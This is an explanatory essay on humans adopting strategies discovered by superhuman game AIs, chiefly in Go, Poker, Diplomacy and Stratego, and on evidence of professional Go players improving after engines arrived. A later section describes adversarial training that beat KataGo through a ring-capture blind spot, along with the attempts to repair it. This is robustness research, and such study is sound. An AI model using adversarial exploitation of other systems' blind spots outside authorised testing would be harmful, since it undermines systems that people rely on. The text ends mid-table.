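# Whether and when humans should adopt strategies discovered by AI that exceed human expertise

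## What it means to adopt a strategy found by a machine

A machine-discovered strategy is a way of acting that an AI system found and that human experts had not found or had rejected. The best-known example is move 37 in the second game of a Go match between AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, and Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo won the match, played in Seoul in March 2016, by four games to one.

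The move was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge of the board. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, and Go players learn from an early age that it belongs on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver, a DeepMind researcher who was in Seoul, recalls that players suspected the person operating the program had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who watched with DeepMind staff in London, adds that he and his colleagues spent an hour or two trying to work out the plan. Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance that a human would play the move at 1 in 10,000.

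The doubt was reasonable. Most moves that strong players never make are bad, and a low probability does not distinguish the brilliant ones from the blunders. Google gave the same figure as for move 37, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only game he won. The rest of the game changed opinion about move 37. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. But Hassabis runs DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, and a single game cannot show how much one stone contributed. AlphaGo's strength as a player was a better reason to take the move seriously.

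### How a program finds what people miss

The first stage of AlphaGo's training made it good at imitating human experts. A neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, learned from the experts' games to predict their next move. The network gives every legal move a probability, which is where a figure like 1 in 10,000 for a move comes from.

The next step was reinforcement learning, which means training a system by rewarding the actions that lead to good results. In Go, the reward depends only on whether the program wins, so training makes the moves that led to wins more likely and doesn't penalise a move for looking strange. AlphaGo trained by playing against itself. This method, called self-play, gave it an opponent that improved as fast as it did and let it play hundreds of thousands of games, far more than any person could. Silver describes the process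 as a long accumulation of tiny discoveries, in which the program tries a variation, keeps it if it works against the current version of itself, and then builds on it.

A later program, AlphaGo Zero, learned from random play, without human games. Over 40 days of training, Silver says, it arrived at all the *joseki* that people play, the standard corner sequences refined over many centuries. It then dropped some of them for sequences of its own, which professionals now study. This history counts in favour of inherited knowledge as well as against it, because the program came to the human patterns independently and played them for a good while before it found something better.

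Training gives the program a general sense of what is promising, and during a game it uses tree search to examine candidate moves. From the position on the board, it follows a move, the possible replies, the replies to those, and so on, like the branches of a tree. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, so no computer can follow every branch. Google Research's *AlphaGo* explains two ways to make the search manageable. A "policy network" restricts it to moves that are likely to be good, and a "value network" estimates the winner from a position partway down a branch, so the search need not run to the end of the game. After following a move's consequences, the search can rank it first even if almost no human would choose it.

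People work under tighter limits. A Go player can read out a few lines of play and must judge the rest by intuition, so it is hard to foresee that a stone will become useful a hundred moves later. Having more people does not necessarily help. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), 14 of 15 all-human populations never found the best strategy in a task, although players could adopt strategies from the previous generation.

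People also avoid early losses. In the board game Diplomacy, players command the European powers before the First World War. Meta built a program called Diplodocus in 2022 to play a version without negotiation. In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, expert player Markus Zijlstra describes a game in which Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its entire homeland and with it any chance of building new units. Experienced players would have considered that homeland vital to defend, but Diplodocus later fought its way back and finished in an extremely strong position.

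Some strategies found by machines break rules that human experts inherited. In poker, human professionals usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017, would sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. Good players had been wrong to ignore such "overbets." Noam Brown, who led the work, says they associated these bets with bad players, who go all in for no reason.

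### Ataraxos and the sources of machine superiority

A more recent claim of superhuman play concerns the game Stratego. *Superhuman* means better than the best human experts on a stated measure, under stated conditions. In Stratego, each side has 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, and players can't identify an enemy piece until it meets one of their own. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. Hidden information also changes which moves are good. *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) gives the example of bluffing, which becomes less effective the more a player does it because the opponent comes to expect it.

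*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that cost less than $8,000 in computing to build. It learned by playing 163 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for sixty years would need more than 700 lifetimes to play that many. A separate "belief network" learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses those predictions to sample plausible boards, plays out 1,000 continuations up to 40 turns deep, and shifts its choice towards the moves that did well. This search takes a little over a second.

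In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. At the 2025 world championship, visitors played another 40 games against the program and won two. *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026.

Top players who studied Ataraxos's Stratego games noticed that it keeps its Scouts, weak pieces that can cross any number of empty squares in one move, deep into the game more than people do. It also plays some bluffs that people consider far too risky. In Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026), Gabriele Farina, one of the program's makers, contrasts it with a person who becomes alarmed and overcorrects when a valuable piece is exposed.

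Where does such an advantage come from? *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) separates three possible sources:

- sheer computing power;
- a new way of reasoning over knowledge that people already have;
- knowledge that people do not yet possess.

Ataraxos can play with its search switched off, which allows a rough measurement of how much computing power adds during play. Its Elo rating is 2095 without search and 2218 with it. By the standard formula, a gap of 123 points means that the stronger version should score about 67% against the weaker. Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo is a flawed measure for Stratego, since the luck in the game compresses margins. Search also improved the program's results in Barrage, a faster variant with fewer pieces. It beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws, when playing without search, and by 31 to 14, with 5 draws, when playing with it, even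 though he had already had 50 games to get used to its style.

So calculation during play accounts for part of the margin, but the network was already slightly better than the champion at Barrage without it. Calculation during play can be turned off to measure its effect, but there is no similar way to separate new combinations of known ideas from knowledge that people lack. Both are in the same trained network, and training it also took an enormous amount of calculation.

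People can adopt only some parts of a strategy found by a machine. Nobody will learn to play out 1,000 continuations in a second. A new use of a familiar idea is much easier to pick up. According to Brown, overbetting was one of the main things the defeated professionals said they would do more of, and it has since become much more popular in high-stakes poker. Players still have to choose the right situations and the right balance of hands for it. People can gain knowledge they lack altogether only if someone finds it inside the network and puts it into a form they can understand, as researchers have tried to do with the chess program AlphaZero.

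### Deferring, copying and learning

Adopting a machine's strategy can mean several things, as a commute can illustrate. Suppose a navigation app directs a driver off the main road and through a housing estate every morning, although that route looks longer on the map.

A driver is *deferring* to a navigation app if she lets it choose her route on each trip and follows it. She is *copying* if she notices the pattern and takes the same turn off the main road every day with her phone off, without knowing why it saves time. She is *learning* if she works out that parents dropping off children at a school block the main road between eight and half past. She can then stay on the main road during school holidays and apply the idea in another town without an app.

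Each approach can go wrong in a different way. The driver who copies will lose time throughout the holidays without knowing it. The driver who defers does well as long as the app has good traffic data, but if it sends her into a flooded underpass, she has no reasons of her own to doubt it. The driver who learns is less vulnerable to both problems, but she may still be slower on most mornings because she can't follow a thousand other cars as the app does. She keeps only the part of the machine's advantage that she can hold in her head, while the driver who defers keeps all of it, including the calculation.

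In Stratego, anyone can copy the habit of holding Scouts back from the examples in AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, a public archive of their 20 games. To learn the strategy, a player would also have to understand what the Scouts are for late in the game and when to use one early.

A person can also learn a strategy and reject part of it. Zijlstra learned from Diplodocus to push for safe territory when under attack instead of guarding his home centres, and says this helped him match the program for a long time in one tournament. He still will not play its full opening as Germany, which depends entirely on a neighbour's goodwill. He suspects it would raise his average result, but he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. Dharna and colleagues see this as a general pattern, in which reinforcement learning favours the best average result while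 people give more weight to the worst case. Some human "errors" therefore look more like the pursuit of a different goal, such as consistent results, which can be a reason to refuse a gamble that would do better on average.

### What a person needs to know before acting

*Opacity* means that people cannot follow the steps that led a system to its answer. DeepMind's staff in London experienced this during move 37, even though their company had built the program. Farina told RMF24, in *Rywale bez szans. Sztuczna inteligencja ograła najlepszych w kolejnej grze strategicznej*, that a person must have the final say over a model's recommendations, and that people therefore must be able to assess the grounds for its decisions before using it. Others think good results can be enough, and much of the disagreement is about how far someone can check an answer without understanding where it came from.

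*Verification* establishes that a result is correct without retracing how anyone found it. For example, a locksmith's customer verifies a key by turning it in the lock. A match score is a weaker check because it reflects how well a player does over many games but doesn't prove that any particular move was correct.

It also gives reason to trust the player only within a *tested range*, the kinds of situation in which someone has shown the strategy to work. AlphaGo's loss after Lee's move 78 shows that the range can have gaps. Self-play makes the problem worse, because a program that trains against itself may seldom meet the positions that a very different opponent would create. Sokota and colleagues trained the belief network with dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network, so that its guesses would hold up better against unfamiliar opponents such as humans.

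Any strategy found by a machine raises four questions: how do we know it is an improvement, can people learn it, do they benefit from it, and who bears the loss if it fails?

Stratego shows how much a claim that a program outplays humans can depend on how the program was tested. Google DeepMind (2022) announced that an earlier program, DeepNash, had "mastered" the game, and cited a top-three ranking on Gravon, an online platform. Sokota and colleagues object that most of the player base had left Gravon by then. They add that DeepNash's opponents did not know they faced a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it. Sokota and colleagues built the rival program, Ataraxos, but their own test of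 it does answer their objections. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for flaws, and earned an extra $100 for every win.

A player may also absorb a new idea without winning more often, or may do better over a season but worse in the one game that mattered. If Zijlstra's gamble as Germany had failed, he would have lost only his own game, whereas a doctor who follows a machine's advice on a treatment is risking someone else's health.

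## Go professionals after AlphaGo

Go has the fullest record of what human experts do after a machine overtakes them. Archives preserve professional games from more than four centuries, and players may not consult a program during a tournament game, so any change in their moves must come from their own skill and preparation. The dates when stronger programs appeared and became available to players are also clear. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, but DeepMind did not release it, so players could only watch it. Leela, the first public program stronger than the best professionals, came out in February 2017, and the open-source Leela Zero followed in October. Many players now study with a newer program, KataGo. Go players call such programs *engines*.

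### A score for 5.8 million moves

Game results cannot show whether professionals as a group have improved, because every game between two humans has one winner and one loser. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) therefore used KataGo to grade individual moves. The study covered the first 60 moves of professional games from 1950 to 2021, about 5.8 million decisions. For each position, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the human's move and after KataGo's top choice. The move's score, called the Decision Quality Index, is 100 minus the difference between the two estimates in percentage points.

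Suppose Black is to move early in a game. KataGo estimates that Black would have a 54% chance of winning after KataGo's preferred move, but only 51% after the move the human plays. The human's move gives up 3 percentage points, so it scores 100 − (54 − 51) = 97. KataGo's move would have scored 100.

Professional Go players' scores hardly changed for 66 years. According to ZME Science's *AI humiliated the world's Go champions now humans are making a comeback*, the yearly medians before 2016 stayed between roughly −0.2 and 0.2 on a scale that starts from the 1950 level. They rose steeply after 2016 and 2017.

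Shin and colleagues also measured how early players leave known sequences of moves. In each game they found the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the archive, and subtracted its number from 60. A game that first becomes new at move 10 therefore gets a novelty score of 50. Scores should decline over time, because every game adds to the known sequences and pushes the first new move later. They did decline at first, but jumped after the engines arrived.

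These averages estimate how good the new moves were, in points of the quality score relative to an ordinary move before the engines arrived. They come from a regression that controls for differences between players and between move numbers.

| | Before superhuman engines | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before the engines, the first new move in a game was on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves, and afterwards it was still about 0.1 points worse. New moves had improved almost twice as much as the rest. The phrase "by increasing novelty" in the paper's title is stronger than these figures support, and Shin and colleagues leave the question of whether novelty caused the improvement to future research.

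### Where in the game, and for whom

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025, *Strategic Management Journal*) examines the years around the change more closely. It grades 749,190 moves from 24,973 major games that 1,241 professionals played between 2015 and 2019. That is only 30 moves a game, and games often run past 200.

Before Leela's release, the average human move left the player 2.47 percentage points less likely to win than the engine's best move would have. After the release, the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Players also chose the engine's best move more often. Moves improved most early in the game, when the outcome is most uncertain.

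Most of the gain came from avoiding bad moves. Choi and colleagues defined an error as any move that cut the player's chance of winning by 10 percentage points or more. Players made fewer of these errors, and the worst mistake in each game became smaller.

Younger professionals improved more than older ones, which Choi and colleagues attribute to younger players being more open to engines and better able to use them. Players at every level improved, and the weaker professionals improved most.

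If the average gap between professionals and an engine shrinks by a third, that doesn't mean an ordinary professional could now beat Lee Sedol. The writer Henrik Karlsson overstated such results when he claimed that after a few years the weakest professionals were better than the strongest players before AI. A commenter on his site objected that an early version of the paper by Choi and colleagues makes no such comparison.

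### Fewer patterns in the corners

The same four researchers also examined what players gave up, in *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2025). They tracked how often each *joseki* pattern, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner, appeared in professional games from 2003 to 2021.

The patterns that had dominated before 2017 quickly went out of use. A pattern that professionals had almost never played rose to 18.7% of play shortly after Leela's release and became the most common of the new era. The combined share of the four most popular patterns, which had been 8–13% for about fifteen years, climbed to 37%.

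Choi and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Here, the index is the sum of the squares of each pattern's share of play. If players used *N* patterns equally often, it would be 1/*N*. The index rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05, as if professionals had gone from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

Professionals now share a few strong favourites but still play many rare patterns, so an index of 0.05 does not mean that only 20 patterns remain in use. The index squares each pattern's share of play, which gives the popular patterns most of the weight. A single pattern with 18.7% of play contributes 0.187², or about 0.035, which is more than two-thirds of an index of 0.05.

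In return, players got corner patterns that, by the engine's estimates, come closer than the old ones to leaving both sides with equal chances, as a good pattern should. Professionals also spend less time on the corners now and more on the later stages, which nobody can prepare for in detail.

The best players changed their corner play the most. From 2003 to 2021, the ten leading patterns rose from about 4% to 66.8% of corner play among the top tenth of professionals, and from about 2.5% to 52.6% among the bottom tenth.

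This seems to contradict the finding in *Strategic Management Journal* that weaker professionals gained most. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. A corner pattern is a chain of moves and replies, and a player who uses one must know what to do if the opponent departs from it. Since engines don't explain their choices, stronger players are better able to work out how to respond.

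Both results can also be true for a simpler reason, which is that one paper measures improvement and the other measures adoption. For example, if a champion loses 1.5 points per move against the engine's choice, adopting every new pattern can gain him at most 1.5 points per move. A lower-ranked professional who loses 3.5 may gain more than that by adopting half of the patterns and avoiding a few blunders. Heavy use of a pattern also doesn't prove that a player understands it. Top players may study more, or copy fashions faster because they play each other so often.

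### A longer view

The loss of variety looks less dramatic over a span of centuries. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the Game of Go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed more than 118,000 games from over four hundred years. Opening play saw an explosion of new ideas in the early 20th century and a die-off during the Cold War, but AI caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in the diversity of opening moves.

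The studies may reach different conclusions partly because they measure different units of play. Players can keep choosing among many first moves while converging on the same eight-move sequence once a corner fight begins. The timescale also matters, since a threefold rise in concentration stands out more against fifteen years of little change than against four centuries of major change.

Beheim also points to a change in who plays whom that may have narrowed play. As diversity declined recently, many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones. Players who all meet each other and see the same games online might converge even without engines. This probably doesn't explain the whole change in the corners, because a slow merging of communities would not quickly make an unknown pattern the favourite. It could have helped the pattern spread once someone had found it.

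*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, October 2026) also dates part of the change to before AlphaGo. It measures tension, which is how much the fate of one part of the board depends on the others. Cerioli and colleagues added a stone at random, recorded how this changed KataGo's predictions of who would end up controlling each point, and repeated the process many times. They then linked groups of stones and contested areas whose prospects shifted together, with stronger links between neighbours. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting table of links, a number that grows when many parts of the board are strongly linked. When tension is high, a single move can affect several fights at once.

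In about 150 professional games from each four-year period since 1980, the total tension over the first 200 moves stayed fairly level until 2007. It rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before.

So AlphaGo cannot have started the rise. Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise coincided with the first programs to use a method called Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone, which appeared around 2006. But those programs were much weaker than professionals, who had little reason to imitate them. The spread of online play is at least as plausible a cause. The data can't establish the cause, because four-year averages date the turn only roughly, and the 2016–2019 period combines AlphaGo's match with the release of the engines that players could study.

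Higher tension does not mean better play. Beginners' games have the most tension because beginners crowd their stones into messy local fights, whereas the tension in professional games comes from groups spread over the whole board. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals have learned to play in more complicated positions but still handle them less well than engines do. In balanced positions, human error rates climb steadily towards the late middle game, while those of engines seem to stay low.

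An official at the Korea Baduk Association (*baduk* is the Korean name for Go) has a less flattering explanation for some of the new complexity. In Segye Ilbo's *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부* (2026), the official says that fights in the centre have become more common because humans can't follow an engine's plan to the end, and a fight often breaks out at the point where they leave it.

### Did the engines cause the improvement?

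Shin and colleagues' 2023 study has no comparison group of similar professionals who didn't use engines. Choi and colleagues say their study of corner patterns also lacks one, but argue that these patterns had been remarkably stable before 2017. This sudden break makes a gradual cause unlikely, but another change in the same two years could have contributed.

An earlier paper, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), does have a comparison group, made up of players doing military service in South Korea. Service takes young men away from professional life for 18 to 24 months, and players in the army had little chance to study with an engine. The study used Leela Zero to evaluate 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020.

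The players with access to engines hardly improved in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, but began to improve after the release of Leela Zero. The players in the army showed no significant improvement in any month except April 2018.

The comparison with soldiers is the best evidence that engines made a difference, but it can't fully separate the effect of engines from the effect of practice. Soldiers could enter at most one tournament a month and had little time for any kind of study, so they lacked practice as well as engines.

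For a year and a half, professionals could see AlphaGo's moves and discuss them with each other, but the quality of their own moves barely improved. Leela Zero then showed them the moves it was considering, the chance of winning after each, and the continuation it expected. Shin, Kim and Kim call this access to the engine's reasoning, which is generous because an engine gives no reasons in words. But a player can try a different move and see how the engine would punish it, which nobody could do with a record of AlphaGo's games.

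#### An engine as the judge

All of these scores depend on an engine's evaluations, and engines misjudge some positions. If professionals train with KataGo and KataGo then scores their moves, they may score higher partly because they have picked up its preferences, including any mistaken ones.

The problem is probably not large enough to explain the results. Engines are so much stronger than humans that their evaluations usually deserve more trust, and evaluations from two different engines showed an improvement. These evaluations are not fully independent, however, because both engines learned through self-play in much the same way. The *Strategic Management Journal* paper provides a better check, reporting that players who make better moves by the engine's estimate go on to win more games.

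Even so, wins against other humans only show that one player has improved relative to another. Testing whether the best humans have improved in absolute terms would require an opponent that stays the same, such as a fixed version of an engine. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, recently played KataGo in a match covered in Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). He became the first human to win a series against an advanced engine, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026). He had a two-stone head start, as CobraCommander, a commenter in an online discussion of the report, pointed out, and humans had previously lost even with that advantage. The result is impressive, but no player from before 2016 faced the same engine with the same head start, so there is nothing to compare it with.

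#### Memorised openings

Perhaps professionals have only learned the engines' openings by heart. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed every human move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that no earlier game contains, so a player can't have memorised the whole position. Quality rose between moves 21 and 50 as well.
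- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's line. These improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between engines to the archive, dated just before the change, so that a human who copied one of these sequences would no longer count as original. The rise in novelty barely changed.

A competitive Go player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale read the same data in September 2025 and found none of this convincing. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, tuesdaybornwhale argues that these tests suit chess better than Go. Chess players memorise whole-board positions, whereas Go players memorise corners and sides separately, and these regions barely affect one another early in the game. A combination of four familiar corners can therefore be new to the archive even when every move in it comes from memory.

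The blogger describes a practice game that, by move 7, differed from every game in a database of 80,000. Yet up to move 36, both players had made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

The same point weakens the other tests. Early in a game, an engine often rates more than ten moves as nearly equal, and strong players know many of them. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may therefore still come from memory, and so may the reply to it. This player estimates that a tournament game involves only five to ten real decisions before move 60, and that the important ones come later. Because the 2021 paper found no improvement in later play, tuesdaybornwhale concludes that professionals have mostly copied openings without understanding them well enough to play better later in the game.

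Another complaint is that a percentage point of winning chance is worth different amounts at different stages of the game. White receives a bonus, called *komi*, to make up for Black's advantage of moving first. On the blogger's computer, White's chance of winning from an empty board is 60% with a bonus of 7.5 points and 44% with 6.5. A single point of territory is therefore worth 16 percentage points when the game is even. Once a player's chance has dropped to 10%, even a terrible move can't lower it by more than 10 percentage points. The score thus makes early mistakes look worse than late ones. But tuesdaybornwhale acknowledges that this matters little when comparing moves from the same stage, as the studies do for the years before and after 2017.

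The objection to the memorisation tests is good. The tests rule out that professionals memorised whole games, but not that they memorised local patterns, and the concentration of corner play suggests that they have memorised many of those. Some trainees say they do this. A ten-year-old who won a world youth title told a Korean newspaper that he uses AI only briefly before tournaments, to study openings.

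The claim that nothing improved after move 60 is less well supported, because it seems to rest on a misunderstanding of how the 2021 paper counts moves. Shin, Kim and Kim count each player's moves separately, and they found improvement in each player's first 50. Those moves run to about move 100 of the game, which is nearly halfway through an average game of 216 moves and well past the stage that the blogger describes as autopilot. The misunderstanding is easy to make, because the 2023 paper itself summarizes the earlier result as learning in "Moves 1 to 60". The 2021 paper found no improvement after each player's fiftieth move.

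Professionals may also have become more skilled at late play even though the quality of their late moves stayed level. If they now reach the middle game in more complicated positions, as Cerioli and colleagues found, they would need more skill to make no more mistakes than before. None of these studies compares late moves in equally difficult positions before and after 2017, so this remains a guess.

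A player who copies a better corner sequence comes out of the corner in a better position, whether or not she knows why. The evidence supports modest gains in the first half of the game, partly from copying. It does not show a general rise in understanding, so how much professionals have learned rather than copied remains doubtful.

### What professionals say about training with engines

*AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think* (Michelle Kim, *MIT Technology Review*, February 2026) describes professionals who train to reproduce an engine's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand them.

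Kim's article reports that Shin Jin-seo opens KataGo every morning and follows the "blue spot" that marks its preferred move. He rearranges the stones on the screen to work out why the engine chose it. Before a match, this takes up most of his waking hours, and he compares it to "an ascetic practice." His nickname is "Shintelligence," and a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League found that his moves matched an engine's 37.5% of the time.

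That figure seems less remarkable next to the roughly 40% that Shin and colleagues found for professionals in general, but the two are not comparable because the 40% covers only the first 60 moves, where the engine's choice is easier to find. Still, the figures show that even the player most famous for resembling a machine chooses a different move from the engine's more often than not.

The main benefit Kim describes is wider access. An official of the Korea Baduk Association told Segye Ilbo that before the engines, the best way to study was to play a professional and review the game together. That depended on living near strong players and being welcome among them. Now anyone with a computer can get a better analysis at home. Kim writes that more women are climbing the rankings as a result. This is plausible, since those with the least access to the old study circles would gain most from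 an alternative, but the rise alone doesn't show that the engines caused it.

The same change has weakened study circles such as Sosohoe, a long-standing group for Korean professionals, as players study alone. Teachers traditionally taught their pupils manners and attitude too, and some in Korean Go worry that this is fading.

Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, regrets a loss of purpose. He learned Go as an art, he told Kim, "But if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art." *Article* (towforce, 2026), a post on a chess programming forum, quotes this remark from the piece. Yet Lee doesn't think the old ways were better in every respect. At a December 2025 lecture reported by Asia Business Daily, he said that engines readily play moves Go pupils are taught never to play, which made him realise that humans were the ones trapped by fixed ideas. *알파고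 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (Jang, 2026) reports that he has also described the difference between his own strength and Shin Jin-seo's as that between heaven and earth.

Ryu Dong-wan, a Go professional who trains about 30 young players in Seoul, lets them use AI alongside practice games. In Kyunghyang Shinmun's *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’* (2026), he warns that children can lose the ability to think for themselves because instant answers are so convenient. He says a pupil who relies on AI before developing a basic understanding and a style may end up able to solve only familiar problems. Ryu tells his pupils to find out why the AI plays a move instead of memorising it.

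Even the best players find that difficult. Another leading professional told Kim that the engine seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension." A 17-year-old trainee of Ryu's regards it as a source of model answers that nobody can fully understand, and thinks it is more important to grasp the concepts and apply them. Shin Jin-seo has probably gone as far as anyone in following an engine. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, he said that engines look only for the move that wins, and that he would now also like to play Go that he can explain.

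## A flaw in superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the engine that Shin Jin-seo and many other professionals study, can lose to an opponent that most amateurs would beat. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo set to play well above the level of any human. Over a month on a public Go server, the same program played more than 2,300 games and earned a novice's ranking.

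### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained their program, the *adversary*, by having it play against a copy of KataGo that did not learn, instead of using self-play. The adversary trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. During its tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could run the network on any position, but they did not use the numerical settings inside it.

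Wang and colleagues first trained the adversary against an early, weaker version of KataGo, because an adversary that lost every game would learn slowly. Each time the adversary won often enough, they moved it on to a later version or let KataGo search more before each move.

The first weakness they found was close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The team added a rule against passing too early, and this adversary then lost every game. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it won by capturing a ring of stones instead. Training this second adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

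KataGo's strength depends on its *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. These are the new adversary's results against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move, even on an expensive home computer. More search helps, but with only 50 games, the true figure in the last row could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%.

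### The ring

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, which are called its *liberties*. Players call a group "dead" if it cannot avoid eventual capture, and they usually leave dead stones on the board because capturing them right away would waste moves.

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game, with KataGo playing Black:

1. The adversary opens so badly that KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90% before move 10.
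2. At move 20, the adversary starts to build a small group that looks dead. KataGo's stones go around it and eventually join up in a closed ring.
3. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. This takes more than 100 moves, and KataGo does little about it.
4. Until move 189, KataGo could still save the ring and win by a huge margin. It misses the chance, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

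By the end, the ring is trapped between enemy stones on both sides. Black's way out is to capture the small group in the middle before the ring runs out of liberties, which is easy because the inner group has few liberties and no means of defence. An amateur sees the danger by counting the liberties of both groups. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up by much of the same team, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate that an amateur would defend correctly virtually every time.

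KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network passes information from stone to stone without detecting when that information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties repeatedly, like someone counting the posts of a round fence without marking the first one, and rate the ring as very safe.

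An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports part of this explanation. They took positions with a closed ring and changed a stone or two to break the ring without changing the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently. So the closed ring causes the error, but the experiment doesn't show that double counting is the reason.

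The adversary learned to get around KataGo's search, which should catch the mistake, by setting traps further in advance. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, the last chance to save the ring came about eight moves before the capture on average, compared with about six in games where KataGo searched less. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions it had lost with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

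### A human uses the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played the same way without a computer's help. In results published in 2023, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that had no connection with the team. It was then the strongest program on the KGS Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the program a handicap of nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat almost any opponent.

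Other Go programs share the flaw. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, and other players have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but Tony Wang, one of the paper's authors, points out that he is a weak amateur and beats the adversary himself. A player that weak should almost never defeat a superhuman program.

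This also makes checking one engine against another less reliable, because Leela Zero and KataGo can both make the same mistake of rating a ring as safe.

Shin Jin-seo's victory over KataGo in July 2026 was a different kind of achievement, and none of the three news reports cited here mentions a ring. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that even after winning the series 2–1 with a two-stone head start, he could not say with confidence that he would beat KataGo consistently on those terms. He had called winning an even game "currently impossible," according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, he won the second game by following a standard sequence of more than 50 moves without error, then cutting a large group in two and winning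 the fight that followed.

The world's best player needed two extra stones to beat KataGo by playing good Go, while Pelrine could give the program nine extra stones and still win. They faced different versions of KataGo, so the comparison is rough.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu responded to the attack by having 0.08% of KataGo's training games start from hand-picked positions with rings. Over the next six months, the original adversary's wins fell to almost nothing. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired network, and the adversary soon won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but it could now build the ring in a different part of the board.

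Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more repairs. In one, they trained a copy of KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that the program faced a new attack each round. In the other, they built a program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

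The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained to beat each program:

| Program | Repair | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | None | 97% | – |
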